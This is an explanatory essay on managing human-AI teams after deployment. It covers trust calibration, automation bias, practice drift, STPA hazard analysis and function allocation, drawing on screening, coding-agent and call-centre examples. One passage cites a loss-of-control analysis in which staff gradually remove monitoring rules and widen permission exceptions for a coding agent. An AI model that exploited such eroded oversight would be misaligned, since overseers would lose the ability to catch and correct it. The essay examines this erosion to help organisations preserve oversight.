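# Managing human-AI teams after deployment: roles, protocols and trust over time

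## What a human-AI team is and why it changes after launch

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that together produce a result none of them produces alone. Hospitals, software companies, banks and armed forces all run such teams. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI in its own work, and the provider is the one that built it. Each team member has a role, which is a part of the work and the authority over it. The team also follows a protocol, which is the agreed set of rules for who acts, who checks, and when to hand over, escalate or stop. The deployer normally settles roles and protocol before launch, but managing the team is continuing operational work, much like safety management in aviation or medicine, because the people, the AI and the work keep changing.

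### Three teams

In standard breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which gave part of that work to an AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

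A developer who directs a coding agent states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent edits files and runs commands to reach it. The developer answers the agent's requests for permission, corrects its course and judges the result. Anthropic puts average use of its coding agent, Claude Code, at 20 hours a week, which is already a large part of some people's working week.

In a call centre, the AI may answer customers first and pass on only the enquiries it cannot resolve. Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a chatbot for simple enquiries so that staff could handle the harder ones. The bank said the chatbot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week and announced 45 job cuts on that basis, but withdrew them weeks later, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

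### What counts as a team

These arrangements have little in common beyond the presence of an AI, and the research is just as mixed. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examined 53 papers containing 54 experiments and sorted the experiments with a taxonomy that psychologists had built for human teams. It looked at how members depend on one another's work, whether they could swap roles, who leads, and how information flows. Five types account for 42 of the experiments.

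| Type | Members | How they work together | Roles | Leadership | Experiments | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | In turn | Different | One member | 18 | A person labels an image after seeing the AI's label |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All at once | Different | Shared | 11 | An AI navigator flies a reconnaissance mission with a human pilot and photographer |
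| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Different | One member | 6 | Each player in a cooking game controls steps that the other cannot perform |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Back and forth | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 | Both score goals in a car-football game |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All at once | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 | Three or four people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

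The screening radiologist fits the AI assistant type fairly well. The developer and the coding agent work back and forth under one leader, which resembles forced dependency, although a competent developer could usually do the job alone. The call centre is harder to classify because its chatbot closes some enquiries without involving a colleague, and a manager outside the conversation sets the rules. Hughes and Habli found no experiment in which members contributed without interacting, and none with an outside manager, so little of this research applies to a deployer with that arrangement. A finding about shared leadership in a football game is also hard to apply to a radiologist who decides alone.

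The review labels many of these teams "long term" because the reviewers judged that the task would recur in real life, not because anyone observed the teams for long. Most of the experiments took place in simulations, laboratory set-ups or commercial games.

Researchers also dispute the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", because "teammate" raises expectations that designers can't meet and obscures the fact that people remain in control. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report focused on military uses of AI, disagrees. Its chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* argues that an AI system can be a team member because, unlike a soldier's map or helmet, it can have an interdependent part in the work. In the report's view, calling an AI a teammate does not make it a person's equal in authority or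 responsibility, just as the dogs that have long worked with the military are not the equals of soldiers.

Hughes and Habli show that a narrow definition of a team, which requires an AI that has its own capabilities and that people perceive as a teammate, would exclude 25 of their 54 experiments, including every AI assistant study. The wider definition seems more useful for managing the work. A detection tool that nobody would call a colleague can still change what a radiologist looks for, and the deployer has to deal with that change.

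The National Academies committee adds that a human-AI team will outperform its members only if people can predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input, and exert control in time.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that the AI will do what is needed in a situation of risk. Reliance is whether the person accepts, checks, overrides or ignores the AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats the two as separate steps in a sequence. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Operators who trust an automated aid may still leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit.

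The gap also occurs in the opposite direction. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists using an AI planning system and heard the remark "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." A questionnaire about trust might not have detected this.

Most people in the field still describe problems with reliance on automation using terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which with an AI means accepting output that is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is under-reliance, or neglecting automation that would have helped, which with an AI means rejecting or ignoring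 output that is right. Some paper-mill operators, for instance, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Problems often start with someone other than the operator, and Parasuraman and Riley use a fourth term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without regard to how that affects human performance.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can far outnumber real alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one case in 1,000, and a detector flags 90% of faults and 5% of cases without a fault. Over 100,000 cases it raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. An operator who learns to ignore the detector is responding sensibly to experience, but will miss the 90 faults it correctly flags.

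The aim is therefore calibration, which means matching how much people rely on the AI to how reliable it is in each case. More trust is an improvement only where the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's suggestion, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. In discussing hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong suggestion, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system raised no alert.

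*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the system gave no alert about a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no system at all. Omission errors were more frequent than commission errors, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions. A missing alert may be harder to catch than a wrong suggestion because it leaves nothing on the screen to question.

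Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the tool's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, the tool was simulated, and few hospitals would keep one that erred on 30% of cases, so the experiment shows that the effect can be large but doesn't establish its size in a clinic.

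*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports contrary evidence from a real-world randomised trial that looked for signs of doctors adopting a chatbot's assessments wholesale. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it is weaker evidence about automation bias because a comparison across all notes does not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

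### What a test before launch measures

A test before launch measures a model either by itself or with people who are new to it. Performance after launch depends on habits, workload, rules and software versions, which keep changing.

A model that scores well alone does not guarantee that a team using it will score well. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, half of them with access to a large language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the conventional group, so testing only the model would have greatly overestimated the team's performance. Later trials look somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence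 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one with a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors also receive training or the AI fits into a collaborative workflow.

Testing the model with users closes part of that gap, but new users gain experience over time. Most studies of AI-assisted decisions cover a single session, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. The reasons are largely practical, and *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) lists bug fixes, recruitment and the difficulty of keeping participants. When researchers do follow people over time, they find changes. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions, in every experimental condition.

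The closest look at what a launch test can miss comes from Ehsan and colleagues, who observed radiation oncology staff at a five-site hospital system through the first 12 months of an AI treatment planner. Early on, planning was 15% faster and plans were slightly better. Meanwhile, a dosimetrist (the specialist who works out the radiation plan) who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand was often stopping at one or two. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning without the AI. The evidence is mostly testimony from 42 people, with no comparison group, and the only check of unaided skill was an informal exercise with a couple of participants, so it can't establish how common the decline is. It does show that speed and plan quality could both look fine while staff did less checking.

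Organisations also react to early performance figures. In *How Klarna's AI Agent Strategy Backfired But Became A Useful Lesson*, Marr (2026) reports that the payments company's customer service AI handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and cut average resolution time from 11 minutes to two. Klarna froze hiring and let its customer service workforce fall from around 5,000 to 3,500. A little over a year later, its chief executive acknowledged that the company had cut too far and lost valuable expertise.

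Five things, then, change after launch:

- People learn when to trust the AI and when to ignore it, and may lose the ability to do the task unaided (deskilling).
- Practice moves gradually away from the procedure that the organisation approved (practice drift).
- Tasks change as users hand over more ambitious work and the AI leaves a harder mix of cases to people.
- The AI changes when the provider releases a new version, or when new inputs or surroundings alter its accuracy (performance drift).
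- The organisation changes its staffing, targets and rules, often because of the AI's early results.

The parts of a human-AI team also change together, which makes a change in any one of them hard to measure. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes the agent's growing autonomy to a combination of users' trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.

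### The case for relying on a better model

Perhaps most of this management is needed only while AI is unreliable. If a model is seldom wrong, accepting its output without much thought is seldom a mistake, and human checks add delay and new errors. The 2024 diagnostic trial fits that view, since the model did better alone than the physicians did with its help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also fits it, reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that automated checks matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic sells the product, but such a high approval rate makes it hard to argue that the prompts made much difference.

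MASAI is stronger evidence because it was a randomised trial with 105,934 women. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (specificity). The rate of cancers found between screenings was no worse. Reading workload fell by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*. Radiologists still read the images under a fixed protocol, so the trial is better evidence for using a good model within a well-defined team than for letting the model work alone.

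The usual reply is that the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and to take over when they must. The National Academies report calls this the automation conundrum. The research behind it used simulated tasks and mostly older automation, but the mechanism does not obviously depend on the technology.

Despite this conundrum, a better model can make the team safer even if reviewers stop checking its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch four in five errors, so 1% of cases go out wrong. A better model errs in only 0.2% of cases, and the reviewers stop looking. Now 0.2% of cases go out wrong, a fifth as many as before. But if an update or a change in the incoming cases returns the error rate to 5%, all of those errors go out, five times as many as at the start. Whether the better model makes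 the team safer therefore depends on whether it stays as reliable as when it was last measured, and on whether anyone is still measuring.

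## How daily work moves away from the approved procedure

A deployer can keep measuring the AI and still lose track of how people work with it. Safety engineers studied practice drift in ships, chemical plants and aircraft before anyone looked for it in human-AI teams. They found that a system that is safe at launch can become unsafe without anyone making a decision that looked bad at the time.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

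Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, beyond which the organisation can't afford to go on; unacceptable workload, beyond which staff can't or won't keep up; and acceptable performance, beyond which the work is no longer safe. People have a lot of freedom inside this space because no procedure specifies every detail of a working day.

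Take an invented hospital team. An AI sorts incoming head scans into an urgent list and a routine list, and a clinician reads the urgent list first. Once an hour the clinician also looks quickly through the routine list and moves up any scan that the AI has underrated. On Rasmussen's model, this hourly check would weaken roughly as follows:

1. The work varies from day to day. The clinician does the check ten minutes late on Monday and looks at half the list on Tuesday. Rasmussen compares such variations to the Brownian movement of gas molecules.
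2. The clinician discovers which variations take less effort and keeps them. This moves the work away from the workload boundary.
3. Managers ask for more scans per shift, which moves the work away from the boundary of economic failure.
4. Both pressures push toward the boundary of acceptable performance, and usually nothing of similar strength pushes back.
5. One day an ordinary variation, such as another skipped check, takes the work across the boundary and a patient comes to harm.

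The clinician gets little warning along the way, because a hospital's other defences against a missed bleed usually keep a skipped check from having any visible effect. The AI sorts most scans correctly, and a worried emergency doctor may telephone. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominates. The clinician also can't tell where the safe limit is, because it depends on what other people do. If emergency doctors have stopped telephoning since the AI arrived, skipping a check has become more dangerous, and the clinician may not know it.

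Rasmussen saw the same pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where separate departments had each made sensible savings on cargo, passengers, schedules and docking. He argued that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

Rasmussen doubted that enforcing the written procedure more strictly would work, since people practically never follow procedures to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by doing exactly what the rules require. He also expected people to adapt to any extra safety margin until they had used it up, and safety campaigns to work only as long as someone keeps up the pressure. He put most hope in showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it. For the hospital team, that could mean a screen showing how long the oldest unchecked scan has been waiting.

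### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire*, Snook introduced the term practical drift to explain how two US Air Force fighters came to shoot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. He defined it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Investigators had found no single culprit after almost two years.

In the friendly fire case, controllers on a radar aircraft normally passed each flight from an en-route controller to the controller responsible for the no-fly zone. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, crews did not do this for helicopters. Helicopters usually stayed near the edge of the zone for a short time, so two handovers probably seemed a waste of effort, and crews had little written guidance requiring them. The habit appeared safe until the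 helicopters flew deep into the zone and the controller responsible for it did not know they were there.

Snook attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that had separated the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews kept helicopters with the en-route controller even when the controllers sat side by side. If they are right, an organisation that only repaired the terminal would leave the habit unchanged.

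Drift can also weaken several safeguards at once. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses an imagined AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. Over several months, permission exceptions accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Human review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce safety.

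Suppose, using invented numbers, that two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, so 1% of errors get past both. If time pressure raises each miss rate to 30%, 9% get past both if the checks are still independent, but up to 30% do if both reviewers skip the same kinds of case. A manager who looked at either check alone would see its miss rate triple, while the team's miss rate could rise as much as thirtyfold. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe a company, so they show how such drift could happen but not how often it does.

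### Safety as a control problem

Rasmussen's account explains why work moves away from the approved procedure but gives a deployer little help in finding which part of a particular team is moving. The engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is more useful for this. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes STAMP as treating safety as a control problem. In this model, an accident happens because someone or something failed to keep the system within safe limits, whether or not any part broke.

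The model has four main elements:

- The controller makes decisions to achieve a goal. In the hospital team, the clinician controls the order in which patients' scans get read.
- A control action is what the controller does to the process, such as checking the routine list or moving a scan up.
- Feedback is the information that comes back, such as the images, the waiting times and any later news of a missed bleed.
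- The process model is what the controller believes about the process, for instance that the routine list hardly ever contains a bleed.

Controllers act on their process model, which can be wrong even when every component works. The handbook's example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected these signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

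Control also has levels. A department head controls the clinician through staffing, targets and protocols, and has a separate process model built from monthly reports. Rasmussen wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." If the monthly reports cover only the number of scans read, the department head can sincerely believe the hourly check is still happening.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis that goes with this model. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. They then draw the controllers, control actions and feedback, and examine how each action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways:

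- The controller does not take the action when it is needed.
- The controller takes the action in a situation where it creates a hazard.
- The controller takes the action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops the action too soon or continues it too long, which applies only to actions that last for some time.

Each entry has to name the situation that makes the action unsafe, because an action that was dangerous in every situation would not be in the design. Finally, the analysts work backward from each unsafe action to explain why a controller might take it.

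### STPA applied to the scan team

For the hypothetical hospital team, the loss is lasting injury to a patient because doctors treated a bleed too late. The hazard is that a scan showing a bleed goes unread for more than an hour. The control action is the clinician's hourly check of the routine list.

| How the check becomes unsafe | Scenario | Feedback that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Not done when needed | The check has found nothing for three weeks. On a busy afternoon the clinician skips it, and a bleed that the AI rated routine waits until evening. | A log of checks due and checks done, and a second reader who promptly reads a random sample of routine scans |
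| Done when it creates a hazard | The clinician starts the check on the hour although an urgent scan has already been waiting for 55 minutes. That scan shows a bleed. | Waiting times on the urgent list, compared between periods with and without a check in progress |
| Done too late | The clinician saves up the afternoon's checks and does them together at five o'clock. A scan that arrived at one has waited four hours. | The time from each scan's arrival to the first human look at it |
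| Stopped too soon | The routine list has grown from 20 scans to 60. The clinician still stops after 20 and never sees the ones the AI rated least urgent. | A record of how far down the list each check went, and a random sample of scans from the bottom |

A daily count of checks would reveal only the first of these problems. The count would look normal even if the clinician did all the afternoon's checks at five o'clock or stopped each one a third of the way through.

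The number of bleeds found by the check is even more misleading. Suppose 400 scans a week go to the routine list and four of them show a bleed. A clinician who does every check finds three of the four. If that clinician starts skipping two checks in three, the number found falls to about one. A manager could easily think the AI has improved, since the check now finds fewer of its mistakes.

Random sampling avoids the confusion because the result does not depend on whether the clinician did the check. But it is slow, because a second reader who samples 40 routine scans a week will find a bleed only about once every two and a half weeks. The department therefore also needs the logs and waiting times, which change as soon as the work does.

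The skipped check can be traced back to the clinician's beliefs. The handbook lists several ways a controller's process model can go wrong: feedback may be incorrect, arrive late or never arrive, the controller may misread or ignore it, or the design may not include it at all. If nobody tells the clinician about bleeds that other wards discover the next day, three quiet weeks look like evidence that the check is unnecessary. A reminder to follow the procedure would not change that belief, but regular reports of missed bleeds might.

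Analysts can treat the AI as a controller too, because it assigns each scan to a list. They can ask the same four questions about those assignments, or about the department head's staffing decisions.

An analysis of this kind describes the team as it was at the time of writing. To keep it useful, Leveson and Thomas advise organisations to write down the assumptions behind each safeguard and check them during operation. The hospital team assumes that the routine list holds about 20 scans, that a clinician is free every hour, and that emergency doctors still telephone. The team can also name signposts, which are events that trigger a review of the assumptions, such as the addition of a second scanner or a new version of the AI.

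The handbook's example is the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany. The safety design relied on two air traffic controllers being on duty, but for some time only one had been on duty at night. It also relied on airlines training pilots to obey the collision-avoidance system when its instructions conflicted with a controller's. One airline had long failed to do so, and apparently nobody was checking.

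### Putting numbers on drift

Checking assumptions shows that something has changed, but not how much the change matters. Two recent papers, one on aviation and one on software, try to measure this.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway or runway with help from a neural network. Several barriers keep it from running off the side. One of them disconnects the network when its position estimates go wrong. The paper defines a barrier's integrity as the probability that it works when needed, and updates the estimate as operating data arrive:

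integrity = (successes in tests + successes in operation) / (tests + operations)

In the example, the barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests, so its integrity at launch was 0.75. To move aircraft off the runway faster, the operator then lets the network run longer before disconnecting it. Over the next ten operations, the barrier meets its original requirement only six times, and the estimate falls to 30/42, or 0.714. The count has to keep using the original requirement, because the data would not show the drift if the operator relaxed the definition of success along with the barrier.

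Denney and Pai feed this estimate into a model of the whole system and calculate a risk ratio, the current estimated probability of an accident divided by the approved probability. Here the ratio is 2.386/1.5998, or about 1.49. The official risk category does not change, so a manager who looked only at the category would miss the increase. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimated probability rises to about 15 times the approved level and exceeds the safety target. The calculation can show these increases even if no aircraft has left the runway. A trend line through successive ratios would show how quickly the risk was growing.

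All these numbers are illustrative, but the method has some weaknesses. Ten operations are very few, and the integrity estimate is uncertain by about 0.07 either way, twice the amount it fell. The formula also assumes that the barrier has a fixed success rate, although drift changes that rate. The barrier worked only 60% of the time in operation, but the older tests keep the estimate above 70%. A team that expects drift would do better to give recent cases more weight.

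The ratio also mixes different causes. In the example, the estimated frequency of obscured runway markings rises by a third, while the barrier's failure rate rises by only a seventh, so most of the first increase in risk seems to come from runway conditions rather than the relaxed practice. A deployer needs to check the separate estimates before attributing an increase in risk to people's habits.

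*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) measures how software services move toward a limit. When a call to another program fails, the software can try again. Each retry may succeed, but it also adds work, so operators limit the share of attempts that are retries.

The method compares the logarithms of each category's share of activity, which makes it sensitive to relative change. A hospital might record 90 full checks, 8 partial and 2 skipped in one month, and 80, 12 and 8 the next. The share of full checks has fallen by only a ninth, but the ratio of skipped to full checks is four and a half times as high. Krasnovsky then calculates how far the system has moved from a reference state, which way it moved most recently, and how much further it could go in that direction before reaching a limit.

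A separate formula distinguishes a change in behaviour from a change in the rule. If *r* is the share of retries and *ρ* is the permitted maximum, the margin is *m* = *ρ* − *r*, and

Δ*m* = Δ*ρ* − Δ*r*

where Δ means the change since the last measurement. This would be useful outside software. A hospital that relaxed its rule from hourly to two-hourly checks would see compliance improve even if clinicians did exactly what they had done before. The formula would attribute the improvement to the new rule.

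Krasnovsky tested the method on eight recorded runs of a demonstration system. In two of them, 20 of 120 attempts were retries, well under the 50% limit. The share of retries had just fallen to that level in one run and just risen to it in the other, but a single reading would not have shown the difference. Keeping the measurements up to date mattered more than using logarithms. A monitor that ignored changes in the software's components made 48 wrong decisions in the 129 assessments it could complete. Two monitors that tracked the changes made no wrong decisions in 304 assessments, and one of them used plain percentages.

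The logarithms did help in another test, which compared 250 runs in which computing power gradually shifted between components with 250 control runs in which it did not. A monitor using raw shares and one using logarithms both detected every shift. The logarithmic monitor was earlier in 207 cases, and its average lead across all 250 was 50 seconds. It also raised false alarms in nine control runs, compared with six for the other monitor. With a stricter threshold that made the false alarms equal, the average lead was about 39 seconds.

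Krasnovsky's limits are administrative figures, and nobody has yet linked them to actual service failures. The paper says that its projected paths are not validated forecasts, and it does not measure the organisational pressures that drive Rasmussen's model. A hospital could adopt the same record-keeping now, but it would have no evidence that acting on the results prevents harm.

### Hindsight and false assurance

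If people never follow procedures exactly, as Rasmussen argues, investigators will find a deviation before every accident. A sceptic could point out that if every team in an industry takes shortcuts and one in a thousand has an accident, the shortcuts don't help anyone predict which team it will be. In the helicopter case, investigators eventually identified more than 130 mistakes, and some of the practices involved had caused no trouble for a long time.

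Some departures from procedure are improvements. Denney and Pai accept that drift can improve performance without making the system less safe, even when part of the original safety argument no longer holds. An organisation that treated every deviation as a danger would bring back wasteful steps and teach staff to hide their shortcuts.

The sceptic's objection is strong against accident reports but weaker against a measurement defined before anything went wrong, as both papers recommend. Such a measurement can show that work has moved away from the approved procedure and by how much, but not whether the change matters. Neither method has yet predicted a real accident. A change is therefore a reason to investigate, after which the deployer may restore the old practice or decide that the new one is better.

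A finished hazard analysis can also create false confidence. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete", but analysts still have to imagine the scenarios within each category and can overlook some. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for writing scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers find gaps. Both aims suggest that the result still depends a good deal on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues likewise expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources.

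The handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found everything older methods found and more. However, the people who wrote the handbook teach and promote STPA, and a method that finds more scenarios can still miss the one that happens.

Organisations can also complete an analysis mainly to have one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on past disasters to warn about risk management that becomes an end in itself, with staff performing the steps whether or not they reduce risk. The scan team can test for this by checking whether anyone has looked at the waiting times since the analysis was finished, and whether anything changed as a result.

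### The person as the last barrier

Many plans for using AI safely count on a person to catch what other safeguards miss. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work on safety at the energy company Equinor, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that current methods rely too heavily on people as the "ultimate barrier". Those methods assume that human oversight is possible and feasible but don't establish that it is.

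Drift makes it especially doubtful that the last reviewer can be relied on, because that reviewer feels the same pressure to save time as everyone else and can easily cut short a review that rarely finds anything. Kroll and colleagues also argue that it is unfair for developers to leave the control of risk to operators and users, because this makes those people responsible for problems they did not create and often can't fix.

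Human review can still work well, as it did in the Swedish screening trial, but radiologists there had a defined task and a fixed protocol, and researchers measured the results. A plan to keep a clinician "in the loop", with no further detail, provides none of these.

Ringstad and colleagues propose applying to AI the methods that the oil and gas industry already uses for safety barriers. A barrier can be technical, such as a system that shuts down equipment, or operational, meaning a safety-critical task that a person or team performs. Technical barriers should be as independent of one another as is practical. Operational barriers depend on staffing, training and work design, so the organisation has to maintain these too. For the scan team, an alarm on any scan that nobody has opened within 50 minutes would be a technical barrier. It would not detect bleeds, but it would still work on a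 busy afternoon when the clinician skipped the check.

The proposal is a framework that has not been tested in a trial and, by its own account, still needs practical tools. It also uses bow-tie diagrams, which place barriers on either side of a hazardous event. Carlucci and colleagues rejected these diagrams for their own analysis because they assume a clear triggering event and trace accidents to failures of individual parts, which can miss a gradual loss of control. That criticism is fair if people draw the diagram once and never update it. But Denney and Pai's calculation, which also uses bow-tie diagrams, detects gradual loss of control because it updates each barrier's success rate from operating data. A hospital could do the same by estimating how many of the bleeds on the routine list its clinician's hourly check catches, and repeating the estimate as the work changes.

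## Deciding who does what, and changing it as evidence comes in

If the hospital finds that its clinician's hourly check now catches only half of the bleeds on the routine list, it has to decide whether to fix the check, give it to someone else or automate it. Engineers call this function allocation, and for decades they treated it mainly as a design decision, made before a system went into use. A deployer whose AI and staff both keep changing does better to treat the division of work as provisional and decide in advance what evidence would change it.

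### From Fitts's list to stages of work

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report that compared people with the machines of the day.

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
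| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Designers who follow the list give each task to whichever side, human or machine, it says is better at that kind of work. Some of its entries are out of date, since software now finds patterns in mammograms very well, but updating them would not fix the method. The list also treats human ability as fixed, when it depends on how the job is designed. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA-led paper on electric air taxis, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out that Fitts's report called people poor *passive* monitors,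 not poor monitors in general. A clinician who glances down a list of scans that the AI has already sorted is monitoring passively. The same clinician might monitor quite well if the job were to open ten of those scans an hour and rate each one before seeing the AI's rating.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, stopped treating a task as a single block. They divided it into four stages and graded the automation of each one separately:

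- information acquisition, such as taking and collecting the scans
- information analysis, such as estimating how likely each scan is to show a bleed
- decision selection, such as choosing which patient comes first
- action implementation, such as moving the scan to the top of the list

A ten-level scale describes how a person and a computer can share decisions. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

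Grading the stages separately can show that an AI has more autonomy than its job title suggests. A hospital might describe its scan AI as an assistant because a clinician makes every diagnosis. But the AI chooses which list each scan goes on without asking anyone. That decision is at about level 7, and it determines how long a patient with a bleed waits.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to pick a provisional level of automation for each stage and ask how it would affect people's workload, awareness, complacency and skill. Designers would then revise the level according to how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. Parasuraman and colleagues thought high automation was acceptable for the information stages if the system was reliable, but they wanted lower levels for risky decisions. Later research, as the National Academies committee summarises it, mostly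 agrees. People are least likely to lose touch with events when AI gathers and combines information, and most likely to when it carries out a whole function, from data to action. Intermediate levels help people stay aware, though generally not enough for them to take over well when the automation fails.

### The work that automation creates

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods attacked an assumption behind both the list and the levels, that a machine could take over a person's task and leave the rest of the job as it was. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Someone has to set the machine up, follow what it is doing, notice when it has gone wrong and step in. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to spend less time dividing up tasks and more time working out how people and machines would coordinate.

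According to the National Academies committee, Kaber and Endsley reply that levels of automation can change over time and give researchers a systematic way to study effects on awareness and workload. This is a fair defence of levels as a description, but it doesn't answer the practical objection, because a deployer can know exactly which decisions the AI makes and still have no idea how many hours of supervision they will require.

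Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, now provide some evidence on those hours for coding agents. They used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more packages of code for review. Finished work, measured by resolved tasks in the firms' tracking systems, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of submissions needed revision. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, and a count of finished tasks can miss improvements in quality. Still, the researchers looked for signs that tasks had become bigger and found none.

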